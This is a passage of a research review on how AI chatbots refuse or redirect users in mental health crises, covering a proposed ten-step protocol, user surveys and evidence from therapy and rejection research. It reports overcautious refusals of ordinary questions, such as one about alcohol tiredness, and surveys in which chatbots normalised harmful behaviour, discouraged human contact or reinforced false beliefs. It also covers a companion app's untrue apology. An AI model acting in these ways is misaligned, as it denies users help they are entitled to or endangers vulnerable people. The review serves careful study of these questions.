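The claim that people seek less help after a refusal is based on an analogy with therapy. Therapists' ethical codes treat ending therapy suddenly, without a transition, as abandonment, and research on attachment suggests that people with a history of rejection find such endings hardest to bear. Ni and Yang concede that a user and a chatbot do not have a therapeutic alliance (the bond and agreement on goals between client and therapist), because they lack shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. The analogy could still hold in part, but nobody appears to have followed users after a refusal to see whether they asked anyone else for help.

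Ni and Yang call their paper a viewpoint, describe its causal claims as heuristic and present their remedy as a design hypothesis. The paper discloses that Ni founded a company that works on human-AI interaction in education and mental health. *JMIR Mental Health* received the paper in December 2025 and stopped considering it a day later, without a stated reason.

The definition is narrower than its name suggests. Ni and Yang attribute the harm to the shift from apparently unconditional warmth to an abrupt refusal, so it should be worst for someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. A curt reply might still hurt the woman in the example, but she was getting help with a letter and had much less of a relationship to lose. A company could then reduce this particular harm by making its chatbot less warm from the start. Ni and Yang do not propose this, though people who worry about dependence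 on chatbots might welcome it.

Complaints can also give a skewed picture of refusals, because a user who felt rejected may post about it, while one who rang the crisis line and felt better has little reason to write about the chatbot. Ni and Yang want studies that separate the harm done by the manner of a refusal from the distress the user already had. A trial could do this by randomly varying how a chatbot words the same limit and following up with the users.

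Ni and Yang argue more convincingly when they compare chatbots with clinicians. A clinician who sends a patient to hospital against their wishes restricts them far more than a chatbot can, but doesn't abandon them, because the clinician explains the decision and stays involved until someone else takes over. A chatbot that deflects also sets a limit, but nobody takes over. Ni and Yang would therefore hold companies accountable for psychological harm that their safety mechanisms cause, which would discourage deflection.

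### Users with no good alternative

Besides their point about liability, Kaveladze and colleagues argue that avoidance withholds support from people who may have no other source of it, and may discourage them from seeking it again. This argument does not depend on a bond between user and chatbot. They think avoidance could worsen mental health across a whole population because so many people use chatbots.

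Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. Of these, 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Only 16%, about 33 people, said AI was their only support, but 70% of that group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with about half of the full sample.

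So the claim is literally true of a minority, though a minority at high risk. But an alternative can exist and still be hard to use. The most common reason respondents gave for turning to AI, at 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, and 21% were afraid of what would happen if they told a professional. One respondent had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him if the respondent went into hospital. A phone number doesn't solve that problem, and if a chatbot offers only the number, the user has no chance to explain it.

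Kaveladze and colleagues base their alternative on community helpers, people without clinical qualifications who are often the first to hear that someone is in trouble. Gatekeeper training prepares laypeople such as teachers and clergy for this role by teaching them to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. A chatbot following this model would be an early point of contact that calms the crisis and leads the user towards more reliable care, without trying to treat them.

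This is a good answer to the objection that a chatbot has no licence. A teacher has no licence to treat suicidal pupils either, but nobody thinks a teacher should just give them a phone number and leave. The comparison has limits. A teacher, unlike a chatbot, can walk the pupil to the counsellor's office and will notice if she is absent the next day. A gatekeeper's task is also meant to be short, and a chatbot that talks to someone every night for months has taken on a different role, even if its makers don't describe it that way.

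Ajmani and colleagues describe "bridge conversations", in which a chatbot helps the user pick one person to contact and work out what to say. About 60% of their survey respondents said they had taken a constructive step after talking to a chatbot: 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. The figures are encouraging, but the survey recruited people who already used AI in crises, and most were satisfied with it. Only four had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Ajmani and colleagues also warn that a bridge conversation may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate help.

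Children need tighter limits. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with young people aged 8 to 18. One participant said that a refusal could confirm a lonely child's belief that reaching out is pointless. But most wanted the chatbot to act as a link to human support, and one preferred the most basic reply, which offered thanks, a little empathy, and a referral to a trusted adult and a hotline. Telling a child to talk to their parents can be dangerous if a parent is the source of the harm. Younger children may not read past the first paragraph, so a careful ten-step conversation would not help them.

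These two studies and the community helper proposal came from overlapping teams that included Microsoft employees, so their agreement that chatbots should act as bridges should not count as three independent findings. Varadarajan and colleagues, who work at universities, make a similar recommendation, which gives it somewhat more weight.

### The Compassionate Completion Standard, step by step

Ni and Yang propose the Compassionate Completion Standard, a ten-step protocol for reaching a safety limit without breaking off the conversation. They borrow from psychotherapy, chiefly the repair of strained relationships between therapist and client, and from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Nobody has yet tested the protocol on users.

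The approach begins before any crisis, when a user starts looking for emotional support. The chatbot explains that it is an AI with safety rules and that it will say so if those rules come into play, which makes a later limit less of a shock. In the landlord case, the chatbot has no chance to explain this beforehand because the woman's first emotional message is the disclosure. The explanation could also do some harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) describes an opinion paper which argues that badly timed reminders of this kind could deepen distress in isolated people.

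Once the user discloses that she is at risk, the system flags the risk internally but does not stop the conversation. Ni and Yang call this a soft hold. In their sample reply, the system suggests slowing down for a moment. This would show her that her message had registered, which a scripted reply might not do. But the sample reply includes no questions for her, and the approach only works if the classifier has recognised what she meant.

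The chatbot then validates her feelings, for example by saying it makes sense to feel overwhelmed. A bare referral leaves out this validation, which may be the main thing many users wanted. But sympathy with her pain can turn into agreement that her life is pointless. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Crisis Text Line, describes tests in which chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal patients. The chatbots gave high marks to warm replies even when experts considered them clinically inappropriate.

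Next, the chatbot explains in plain language that its safety rules may limit the topic, and asks how that feels to hear. This would be better than an unexplained refusal if she had asked for dangerous information, but she has asked only to talk. Announcing a limit would introduce an unnecessary refusal and turn the conversation towards the chatbot's rules.

The next step is probably the most useful. The chatbot offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, drafting a message to someone she trusts or planning a call to a helpline, and asks what would make reaching out easier. She has told nobody, so help with the wording could determine whether she contacts a friend. However, a menu presents a calming exercise and a call for help as equal options, and a person in danger may well choose whichever is less frightening.

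Throughout, the chatbot should match the strength of her feelings in a steady tone and avoid sounding scripted. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81% of respondents had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received them more often also reported worse outcomes after their conversations. But in Ni and Yang's sample line, the chatbot promises to take a step together "within what's safe for both of us". The chatbot is in no danger and cannot be the kind of partner those words suggest.

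It then takes responsibility for the limit and makes clear that she did nothing wrong, which removes the blame a bare refusal can imply. But with a user who is looking for dangerous information, this could make the limit sound arbitrary, as if different wording might get around it.

The next step is what Ni and Yang call a warm handoff. In crisis care, the term normally means putting the person directly in touch with someone who can help. Here the chatbot helps her plan what to say when she reaches out, or continues the calming exercise if she prefers. The second option could keep her talking to the chatbot all evening. A direct connection would solve that, but Zuromski and colleagues say it is unknown whether one made by a chatbot leads to better outcomes, and users disagree about whether they want one. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to an explicit suicidal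 disclosure, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last. People without recent suicidal thoughts strongly preferred resources or a handoff to further conversation, but those with two or more markers of risk had almost no such preference.

The chatbot then checks whether the plan works for her and offers to change it. Unlike a hotline message, this gives her a chance to say that she was never going to make the call. But her agreement does not prove that she is safe, just as signing a no-suicide contract would not. If she is about to act, the plan cannot depend on her consent.

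Finally, the chatbot sums up what she has done and invites her to come back and build on it. This softens the ending, but it also makes a promise the system may be unable to keep. In a test that Crisis Now reported, a user who asked for urgent help with suicidal thoughts received a notice that they had reached the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. A new conversation may also have no memory of the old one. Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers not to promise permanent presence or guaranteed confidentiality. They found that people whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking tended to rely on the chatbots more, although they could not tell from the survey which came first.

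Two omissions matter more than the weaknesses of any single step. The sample lines include no question about whether the user is thinking of suicide or is safe now, and the checklist has no separate procedure for emergencies. It helps a chatbot refuse kindly, but the woman needs somebody to find out how much danger she is in. If the chatbot took one step per reply, it would first mention a helpline in its fourth reply after her disclosure. Ni and Yang recognize the risk of delay and call for trials to check whether the compassionate steps prolong dangerous conversations.

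The chatbot could fix much of this by acknowledging the disclosure, asking directly about suicide and giving the crisis line in its first reply, then using the remaining steps to deal with whatever stops her from using the line. Respondents to the Varadarajan survey seem to want something similar. They ranked acknowledgement followed by standard crisis resources first among the six replies, ahead of showing the resources immediately.

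### What the two sides agree on

Supporters and critics of quick referral both want chatbots to withhold information that users could use to hurt themselves. The Compassionate Completion Standard keeps that refusal but changes how the chatbot delivers it. Both sides also want the user to end up with human help, and Whiteside and the Kaveladze team both call the ideal chatbot a bridge.

They disagree about how long the user should rely on the chatbot before turning to human help, and about what the chatbot should do if she refuses that help. Their answers depend on four factual questions.

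Deflection clearly hurts some users, but it is less clear whether the hurt raises their risk or lasts beyond the evening. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, a clinical audit, found three patients who reported worse suicidal thoughts after using chatbots, and several patients described replies that felt dismissive. The audit did not separate refusals from other bad replies, so it cannot show whether refusals made anyone worse. A supporter of referral can also accept that deflection hurts and still think it is justified to prevent something worse.

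A short reply may be enough if most people who receive a crisis number use it. Zuromski and colleagues call giving the number a bare minimum and object that it leaves the next step to the user. They work for an organization that answers messages from people in crisis, so they have no obvious reason to play down the value of a referral. None of Ajmani's respondents reported contacting a helpline after the chatbot conversation, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. In the Varadarajan survey, people whose chatbots more often suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to report contacting a professional, but suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person. Both surveys relied on respondents' memory, and neither was designed to test the effect of a referral.

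Critics of refusals have a harder time showing that it is safe to keep talking. More than half of the Varadarajan respondents said a chatbot had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 44% among those without active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 67% among those with them. The two groups may have used different chatbots in different ways, so the gap does not prove that the chatbots treated suicidal users worse. But people with recent suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as everyone else and more of the harms. Even a conversation without these problems could delay help if the user finds it sufficient. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) takes one approach to studying this by counting how many times a user has to refuse before the chatbot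 stops suggesting human help.

**Can training produce the right behaviour?** To stay engaged safely, a model must be warm without agreeing too readily, withhold some information without becoming cold, and keep suggesting human help without nagging. Ni and Yang leave open how developers would build their protocol into a model. According to the Raines, ChatGPT kept talking but did not do so safely. If developers cannot reliably make a model stay engaged and safe, a short reply with a phone number may be safer than a longer conversation, even for some of the users whom the short reply hurts.

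## What research on therapy and social rejection supports

Critics of deflection compare it to a therapist abandoning a client. Ni and Yang also compare an abrupt refusal to a rupture, a strain or break in the relationship between therapist and client. These comparisons draw on research about therapy, professional ethics and social rejection, most of which is not about chatbots.

### The alliance and the outcome of therapy

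In the 1970s the American psychologist Edward Bordin divided the therapeutic alliance into three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and a bond between therapist and client. By this definition warmth alone is not enough, because a client can like her therapist and still think the exercises are pointless.

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined the results of 295 samples with more than 30,000 patients between them. Patients with a stronger alliance tended to do better. The correlation was 0.278, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and squaring it shows that the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Put another way, if someone picked two patients at random, the one with the stronger alliance would have the better outcome about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if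 the two things were unrelated. (This calculation assumes that both scores follow a bell curve.)

The correlation was negative in only 2% of cases, and it was similar across types of therapy. This doesn't prove that a good alliance makes people better, since patients who are already improving may think more highly of their therapists. The correlation was indeed higher when researchers measured the alliance near the end of treatment (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22). But 66 studies also reported the correlation after adjusting for factors such as how ill the patients were at the start, and the adjustment barely changed it. An experiment could settle the matter, but it would be unethical to instruct therapists to get on badly with their patients.

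Even if the alliance does cause improvement, these figures describe a relationship over weeks or months of treatment. Flückiger and colleagues point out that no single response can represent the alliance. We therefore can't use their result to estimate how much damage one bad reply does.

### Ruptures and repair

Research on ruptures looks more closely at single events. In a rupture, a client might say the therapy is going nowhere, or might just become quiet and agree with everything. To repair the rupture, the therapist has to notice it, ask what went wrong, accept their own part in it, and perhaps change the task or explain it better.

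Eubanks, Muran and Safran published a meta-analysis of this research in 2018, and a version appears in the handbook chapter *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019). Across 11 studies of 1,314 patients, repairing ruptures was associated with better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.29 and a wide plausible range of 0.10 to 0.47. Patients who were doing well anyway may have found ruptures easier to repair.

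Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the possibility that clients benefit more from a rupture that is repaired than from having no rupture. The pooled comparison can't show this, because the patients in the comparison group had ruptures too. This possibility would be a poor reason to let a chatbot upset people and then apologise.

The same chapter also covers six studies, with 276 trainees, that compared therapists trained to repair ruptures with therapists who had no such training. Patients of the trained therapists did not do significantly better (the correlation was 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero). This result is quoted less often but matters more for chatbot design, because Ni and Yang's protocol amounts to teaching a chatbot the steps of repair. If teaching those steps to therapists has no clear benefit for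 patients, a company should not assume that writing them into a chatbot's instructions will benefit users. The effect of training looked stronger in brief treatments, which is slightly more encouraging.

A therapist also has time to notice that something went wrong. The client may come back the next week looking sullen, or cancel, and the therapist can call. A chatbot user can quit with one tap. Even in therapy, clients with a weaker alliance with their therapist are more likely to quit. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,301 participants, found a moderately strong relation between alliance and dropout.

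### The alliance and suicidal thoughts

Evidence is mixed on whether a stronger relationship with the therapist is linked to less suicidal ideation. *The relationship between the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy and suicidal experiences* (Huggett, Gooding and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies that were too varied to pool. In three of them, clients who rated the alliance highly early in therapy had less suicidal ideation later, in one case two years later. However, two of the three used the same trial. Several other studies found no relation, and in one, clients with a stronger alliance after a month had slightly more severe ideation at that point.

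Huggett and colleagues say in their abstract that a strong early alliance was related to later reductions in suicidal ideation and attempts. In their detailed results, however, they draw no firm conclusion about whether the alliance predicts change in ideation over time, and they describe the findings on later attempts as contradictory.

A larger study, *Therapeutic alliance and suicidal ideation in brief cognitive behavioral therapy for outpatients* (Melzer, Forkmann and colleagues, 2024), has since analysed 643 German patients who had 12 sessions of therapy. The alliance at the fourth session did not predict how much their suicidal thoughts changed. The result was the same among the 273 patients who had such thoughts at the start, most of whom improved.

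The relationship may still be important in a crisis. Few of the patients were severely suicidal, and their therapy was aimed at problems such as anxiety and depression. Of the 1,667 who began, only 643 completed the final questionnaire, so the study may have missed patients who quit because of a bad relationship with their therapist.

Treatment can also improve the relationship between clinician and patient without preventing suicide attempts. In a method called Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality, the two work together to identify what is driving the patient's suicidal thoughts. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the method was associated with a better alliance and better results on suicidal thoughts, but did not reduce attempts compared with other care. Attempts are rare enough that trials can miss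 a real effect. Still, a user who feels understood is not necessarily safer.

### What counts as abandonment

*6 Strategies for Ethical Termination of Psychotherapy* (Barnett, 2016) defines abandonment as a failure to meet a client's ongoing treatment needs appropriately. A therapist can end treatment without abandoning the client by discussing it with them first, giving notice and providing referrals. Going on holiday without arranging cover may be abandonment, even if the therapist plans to come back.

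The rules are stricter in a crisis. NASW-CA News' *Termination* advises social workers in California not to end treatment with a client in crisis, and preferably to postpone ending it until steps are in place to deal with the crisis. Psychiatric Times' *Psychiatric Abandonment* states that doctors must continue treatment until the patient can be reasonably sure of adequate treatment elsewhere. Giving someone a phone number would not meet that standard, because the doctor would not know whether anyone had taken over.

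If a client tells a psychologist that she has a plan to kill herself and refuses to go to hospital, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows the psychologist to disclose confidential information without her consent to protect her from harm, where the law permits it. A careful psychologist will have explained this exception at the first session. The psychologist tells her what is about to happen and why, calls the people who can keep her safe, tells them what they need to know, and stays until they take over. Afterwards the psychologist contacts the hospital and arranges to see her again, or makes sure somebody else will.

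The client may be furious and feel betrayed, and the alliance may not survive, but the psychologist has not abandoned her because she has had care throughout. Ni and Yang define Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm by what the user suffers, whereas abandonment in professional ethics depends on whether the clinician left a gap in care. A user can therefore feel abandoned by a chatbot that did the right thing, or feel content with a long chat while having nobody to look after her.

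The charge of abandonment does not literally apply to a chatbot. These duties begin when a professional takes someone on as a client, and the woman with the landlord's letter is not a client. A doctor who hears the same disclosure from a stranger at a party would not be abandoning a patient either, but most people would still think badly of the doctor for reciting a phone number and walking away.

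The ethical rules are more useful to designers as a description of how to end care decently. The clinician warns the client that care will end, discusses it with them, refers them somewhere suitable and covers the gap until the new care begins. A chatbot that deflects a user provides only the referral, often a generic one. It could also give the warning and discuss it, but it can't cover the gap unless the company employs people to do so.

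### Asking about suicide

Some people worry that asking someone directly about suicide could give them the idea. If it did, a chatbot would have a good reason to avoid the subject, and the main question in a safety assessment would be dangerous.

Gould and colleagues (2005) tested whether asking teenagers about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, a study of 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. All the students took a survey, but only a randomly chosen half received questions about suicide. Two days later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had had suicidal thoughts since the first survey. Of the students who had already been asked about suicide, 4.7% reported such thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The students asked about suicide were also no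 more upset than the others, even among those who were depressed or had attempted suicide before.

In *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, Crawford and colleagues (2011) ran a similar trial with 443 British primary care patients who showed signs of depression, and again found no evidence that asking about suicide caused suicidal thoughts. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. A later meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues (2018), *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among people exposed to questions or other material about suicide.

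These studies cannot rule out harm to an occasional individual, and they don't show that it is safe to bring up suicide repeatedly in one evening. The researchers also usually had a plan for helping anyone whose answers worried them. But the New York students answered a questionnaire, so the result didn't depend on a trusting relationship with whoever was asking, which makes it one of the easiest findings to apply to chatbots. Fear of planting the idea is not a good reason for a chatbot to avoid asking once, plainly, whether a user is thinking of killing herself.

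### Brief contact after a crisis

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who wants chatbots to act as bridges, told Frances that her group of clinicians and researchers had urged AI developers to learn from established methods, including "Caring Contacts". These are short, friendly messages that a hospital or clinician sends someone after a suicidal crisis.

The idea of keeping in touch with people after a suicidal crisis goes back to a trial by Motto and Bostrom (2001), *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*. The trial followed 843 people who had been in hospital because they were depressed or suicidal and had then refused further treatment. Staff wrote to a randomly chosen group at least four times a year for five years and did not write to the rest. The letters were brief, expressed interest in how the person was getting on and made no demands. For the first two years,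 the suicide rate was significantly lower among those who got letters. The gap then narrowed and had disappeared by the fourteenth year.

Later trials have had mixed results. In *Postcards from the EDge*, Carter and colleagues (2005) studied 772 Australians treated at a hospital after self-harm, and sent about half of them eight postcards over a year. Similar shares of the two groups returned to the hospital after harming themselves again (15.1% with postcards and 17.3% without), but the postcard group had about half as many repeat episodes in total. Milner and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards*, which pooled trials of letters, cards and phone calls. Brief contact reduced the number of repeat episodes per person, but did not significantly reduce the share of people who harmed themselves again or the number who died by suicide.

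*Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters* (Fleischmann et al., 2008) reports a World Health Organization trial in Brazil, China, India, Iran and Sri Lanka. After a suicide attempt, 1,867 people received either usual care or usual care plus an hour-long information session and nine follow-up calls or visits. Over 18 months, 2.2% of those who received only usual care died by suicide, compared with 0.2% of those who also received the session and follow-up. The number of deaths was small, and usual care in some of these places involved very little follow-up, so the programme might achieve much less elsewhere.

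Text messages, the format closest to a chatbot, did less well. *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention* (Comtois et al., 2019) reports a trial of 658 members of the US military who had reported suicidal thoughts. Some of them were sent 11 text messages over a year. The messages made no difference to the main outcomes, current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to hospitalization or evacuation. Fewer people who got the messages reported a suicide attempt (9% against 15%), but this was a secondary outcome and needs confirming.

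These trials used brief, fairly standardised messages rather than long conversations, which could lend some support to short replies. However, the sender already knew of the crisis and wrote repeatedly without waiting for an answer, whereas a helpline notice comes with no such follow-up.

A company could have its chatbot check on a consenting user the next day, in imitation of Caring Contacts. In that program, people learned from the letters that somebody at the hospital remembered them. An automated message would lack this important part, and a new trial would be needed to find out whether it has any of the same effect.

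### Exclusion by a computer

In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) tested whether people can feel rejected by software. Participants played Cyberball, a simple computer game in which three players throw a ball to one another. In some games, the other two players soon stopped throwing the ball to the participant. Some participants believed these players were people, while others knew a computer controlled them.

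Excluded participants reported a lower sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning in their lives than included participants. It made hardly any difference whether people or a computer had left them out. In a second experiment, exclusion lowered scores even among some participants who were told that the other players were following a script and had no choice about where to throw.

Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot should explain a limit as part of its design. This may stop the user from blaming herself, but she may still feel excluded. The Cyberball result suggests that people can feel this way even when they know that nobody chose to exclude them.

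The immediate effect of ostracism is well established. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink et al., 2015) combined 120 studies using Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game, with nearly 12,000 participants, and found a very large average effect. But researchers often measure the effect by asking people how they felt during the game, and much of it soon fades. *How long does it last?* (Zadro, Boland and Richardson, 2006) found that socially anxious participants had recovered less than the others after 45 minutes. If refusals work in the same way, most users would get over them within the hour, but a user in crisis might take longer.

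Being left out of a ball game is also quite different from hearing that a chatbot can't discuss what you have just told it. Two newer experiments come closer. For *The bionic blues* (2018), Nash and colleagues had people play a board game with a humanoid robot. Afterward, the robot told some of them that it would like to see them again and others that it would not. The people it rejected had lower self-esteem than those it told neither.

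De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas made 128 participants feel ignored in a mock social network, then had them describe the experience to a chatbot (*Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion on Mood*, 2020). The chatbot replied with sympathy to half of them and only acknowledged what the rest wrote, for example by thanking them for their feedback. Those who got sympathy ended up in a better mood than the others.

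The bare acknowledgement is much like a deflection. But the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the flat replies made people feel worse or just failed to cheer them up. The participants had been snubbed by strangers in a laboratory exercise, and a difference in mood over a few minutes is weak evidence about suicide.

### Belonging, burden and the wish to die

The interpersonal theory of suicide offers a possible link between rejection and suicidal thoughts. Thomas Joiner proposed it in 2005, and Van Orden and colleagues (2010) set it out in detail in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*. In this theory, a person develops a desire for suicide from two painful beliefs. One is that they do not belong, meaning that they are lonely and have no mutually caring relationships. The other is that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them.

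Either belief alone can produce a passive wish to be dead. When a person holds both and sees no hope of change, the wish becomes an active desire for suicide. Even then, most people do not make a lethal attempt because, according to the theory, this also requires a capability people acquire by getting used to pain and fear.

A deflection could, in principle, strengthen both beliefs. The woman with the landlord's letter might take it to mean that she doesn't belong anywhere, or that her problems are too much even for a machine.

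Research supports the theory only partly. *A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal–Psychological Theory of Suicidal Behavior* (Ma et al., 2016) covered 66 studies and found the best support for the link between feeling like a burden and suicidal ideation. The evidence on belonging was less consistent. *The interpersonal theory of suicide* (Chu et al., 2017) combined 122 samples and found that feeling like a burden and feeling that one doesn't belong were together related to suicidal ideation, as the theory predicts, but only modestly. Other combinations of the theory's factors were about as strongly related. Many of the studies measured everything at the same time, so it is often unclear whether people felt like a burden before they became suicidal or after.

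That is a problem for critics who rely on rejection alone, since rejection seems to bear more directly on belonging, where the evidence is weaker. The stronger finding fits the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which many people had turned to AI because they didn't want to burden anyone. A chatbot that tells such a user to call a friend is recommending what she is trying to avoid, so it would have to ask why she thinks her friend would mind.

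Staying in the conversation also has limits under the theory. However much it relieves the user, she does not find out that her friend would rather have known, and a chatbot cannot provide the mutual care that belonging requires under the theory.

### How much of this applies to chatbots

*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy et al., 2021) analysed questionnaires from 36,070 users of Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot that has since closed. Within days of starting, users rated their bond with Woebot about as highly as people in other studies had rated theirs with human therapists. Some of the researchers worked for the company that made Woebot, and people who disliked the app had probably stopped using it before they could answer.

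The bond may not be the most important part, though. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), a meta-analysis of 40 samples with 2,864 participants, examined Bordin's three parts separately. Agreement on tasks had a correlation of 0.25 with the outcome, agreement on goals 0.19, and the bond 0.12. The programmes treated mental health problems over the internet, so these figures may not apply exactly to general assistants. Still, they suggest that a chatbot would help more by working with the user on something she finds useful, such as a message to her sister, than by telling her how much it cares.

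Some evidence suggests that being heard by a machine can help. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people talk to what they believed was either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote the replies in both cases. Talking about feelings helped people about as much whichever partner they thought they had. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, but that people felt less heard when they knew the replies came from an AI.

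So a refusal can plausibly hurt a vulnerable user, and an attentive reply probably relieves some of that hurt. The evidence on asking about suicide also applies fairly directly to chatbots, but the correlation between therapeutic alliance and outcome does not, because it comes from treatment where both people have agreed on goals and the therapist is responsible for the result. None of the studies of therapy or exclusion shows that a chatbot's refusal makes anyone more likely to attempt suicide.

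The trials of continuing contact would be the hardest for a chatbot to imitate. A hospital or clinic kept patients' addresses and continued writing to them even when they didn't reply. Most chatbots wait for the user to come back, so a chatbot that has upset someone may have only its next message to put things right.

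## How users and clinicians experience refusals

Therapy research makes it plausible that refusals hurt, but it can't describe what receiving one is like. Tang and colleagues asked people who had received one, and presented their work at a computing conference in June 2026. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while looking for support. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

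They define a refusal broadly, as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user could expect in context. The definition therefore implies some disappointment, because a user who got what she expected does not count as having been refused.

### Ratings close to neutral

Everyone in the survey read short scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone, and rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Users gave an average rating of 3.64, slightly towards harmful, and professionals gave an average of 4.07, almost exactly neutral.

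Respondents probably disagreed strongly, even though the averages were near the middle of the seven-point scale. The standard deviations were 1.92 for users and 1.70 for professionals, which is a wide spread. If each respondent counted once, the gap of 0.43 between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.50, so chance could easily explain it.

Together, the two groups rated the effect of a refusal at 3.49 over the same day and 4.07 over days, weeks or longer. They expected a refusal to hurt a little at first and then make little difference either way. But they were predicting how a stranger in a scenario would react, and nobody measured how a refused user was doing a month later.

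The scenarios may also have lowered the scores. Tang and colleagues based seven of them on 11 news articles and seven social media posts, which they found using search terms such as "refuse", "reject" and "stopped working". They acknowledge that people post about bad experiences more than good ones.

### Before the refusal

Tang and colleagues divide a refusal into five phases: what the user expects beforehand, what triggers the refusal, how the chatbot words it, where it refers the user, and what happens afterwards. The division is useful because better wording can't fix a problem that began in an earlier phase.

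One man had read in newspapers about people talking to AI characters, and his friends had told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend and was angry when it would not discuss something, because he thought a friend should talk about anything. A woman with a disability first used ChatGPT for administrative tasks, then began having very personal conversations with it after a parent died. Talking to it saved her energy for the people in her life, and she thought she would be lonelier without it.

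The professionals worried that nobody has settled what kind of relationship a user has with a chatbot. The boundaries between therapist and patient took decades to work out, partly because some therapists abused their patients, whereas a chatbot can be the same person's doctor, financial adviser and romantic partner. Users and professionals both wanted the chatbot to explain its limits early on. One professional suggested a label like those on medicines, listing signs that the chatbot had started to do harm.

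### When the system misreads the user

Several users felt the system had mistaken them for someone else. When a man over 65 mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and he began to wonder what would happen to what he had told it. The chatbot told a woman who was discussing a prayer that it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do.

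When a chatbot would refuse, clinicians would usually ask a question. In one scenario, a user asked where to find methamphetamine. A therapist said she would want to know what the person hoped to get from it, and suggested that they might have a landlord who would accept the drug instead of rent. The users wanted chatbots to ask too, though they recognised that some people would lie.

The refusals that users described in most detail concerned alcohol, a prayer and a quarrel with a stranger online, not suicidal thoughts. This limits how far their complaints apply to the woman with the landlord's letter. If a chatbot answers her disclosure with a phone number, it may have interpreted it correctly. A clarifying question about her intentions would then help to establish how much danger she is in, rather than correct a misunderstanding.

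### Shame, anger and the case for a plain refusal

The woman with a disability felt shame the first time a chatbot told her that a subject was inappropriate. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend became angry and sad, and said it was like losing a friend. Another man felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot would not help him with the online quarrel, although he knew it was a machine following safety rules. His reaction fits the laboratory finding that people can feel excluded by a computer even when they know it is a computer.

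The woman who had felt ashamed preferred hard refusals, though she agreed that soft ones could be gentler for new users. With a hard refusal, she knew that something she had written had set off the system. A soft refusal mixed stock phrases into paragraphs that appeared to continue the conversation, so she found it harder to work out what was going on. She said this "pollutes the voice" of the thing that was supposed to support her.

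She is one experienced user, and others may feel differently. But if she is right, a company that makes its refusals less noticeable could receive fewer complaints while its regular users learn to distrust every warm reply.

Users also noticed whether a refusal seemed to blame them. The same woman liked a message in which Replika, a companion app, apologised and explained that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. Such a message spares the user's feelings, but it is untrue if the company has decided that the app will never discuss the topic. She also imagined a "listening mode", in which a user could go on writing while the chatbot held back its usual replies. This might comfort someone who was grieving, but for someone in danger it could be worse than being given a hotline number, because she could write all night without anybody asking whether she was safe.

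### The referral and afterwards

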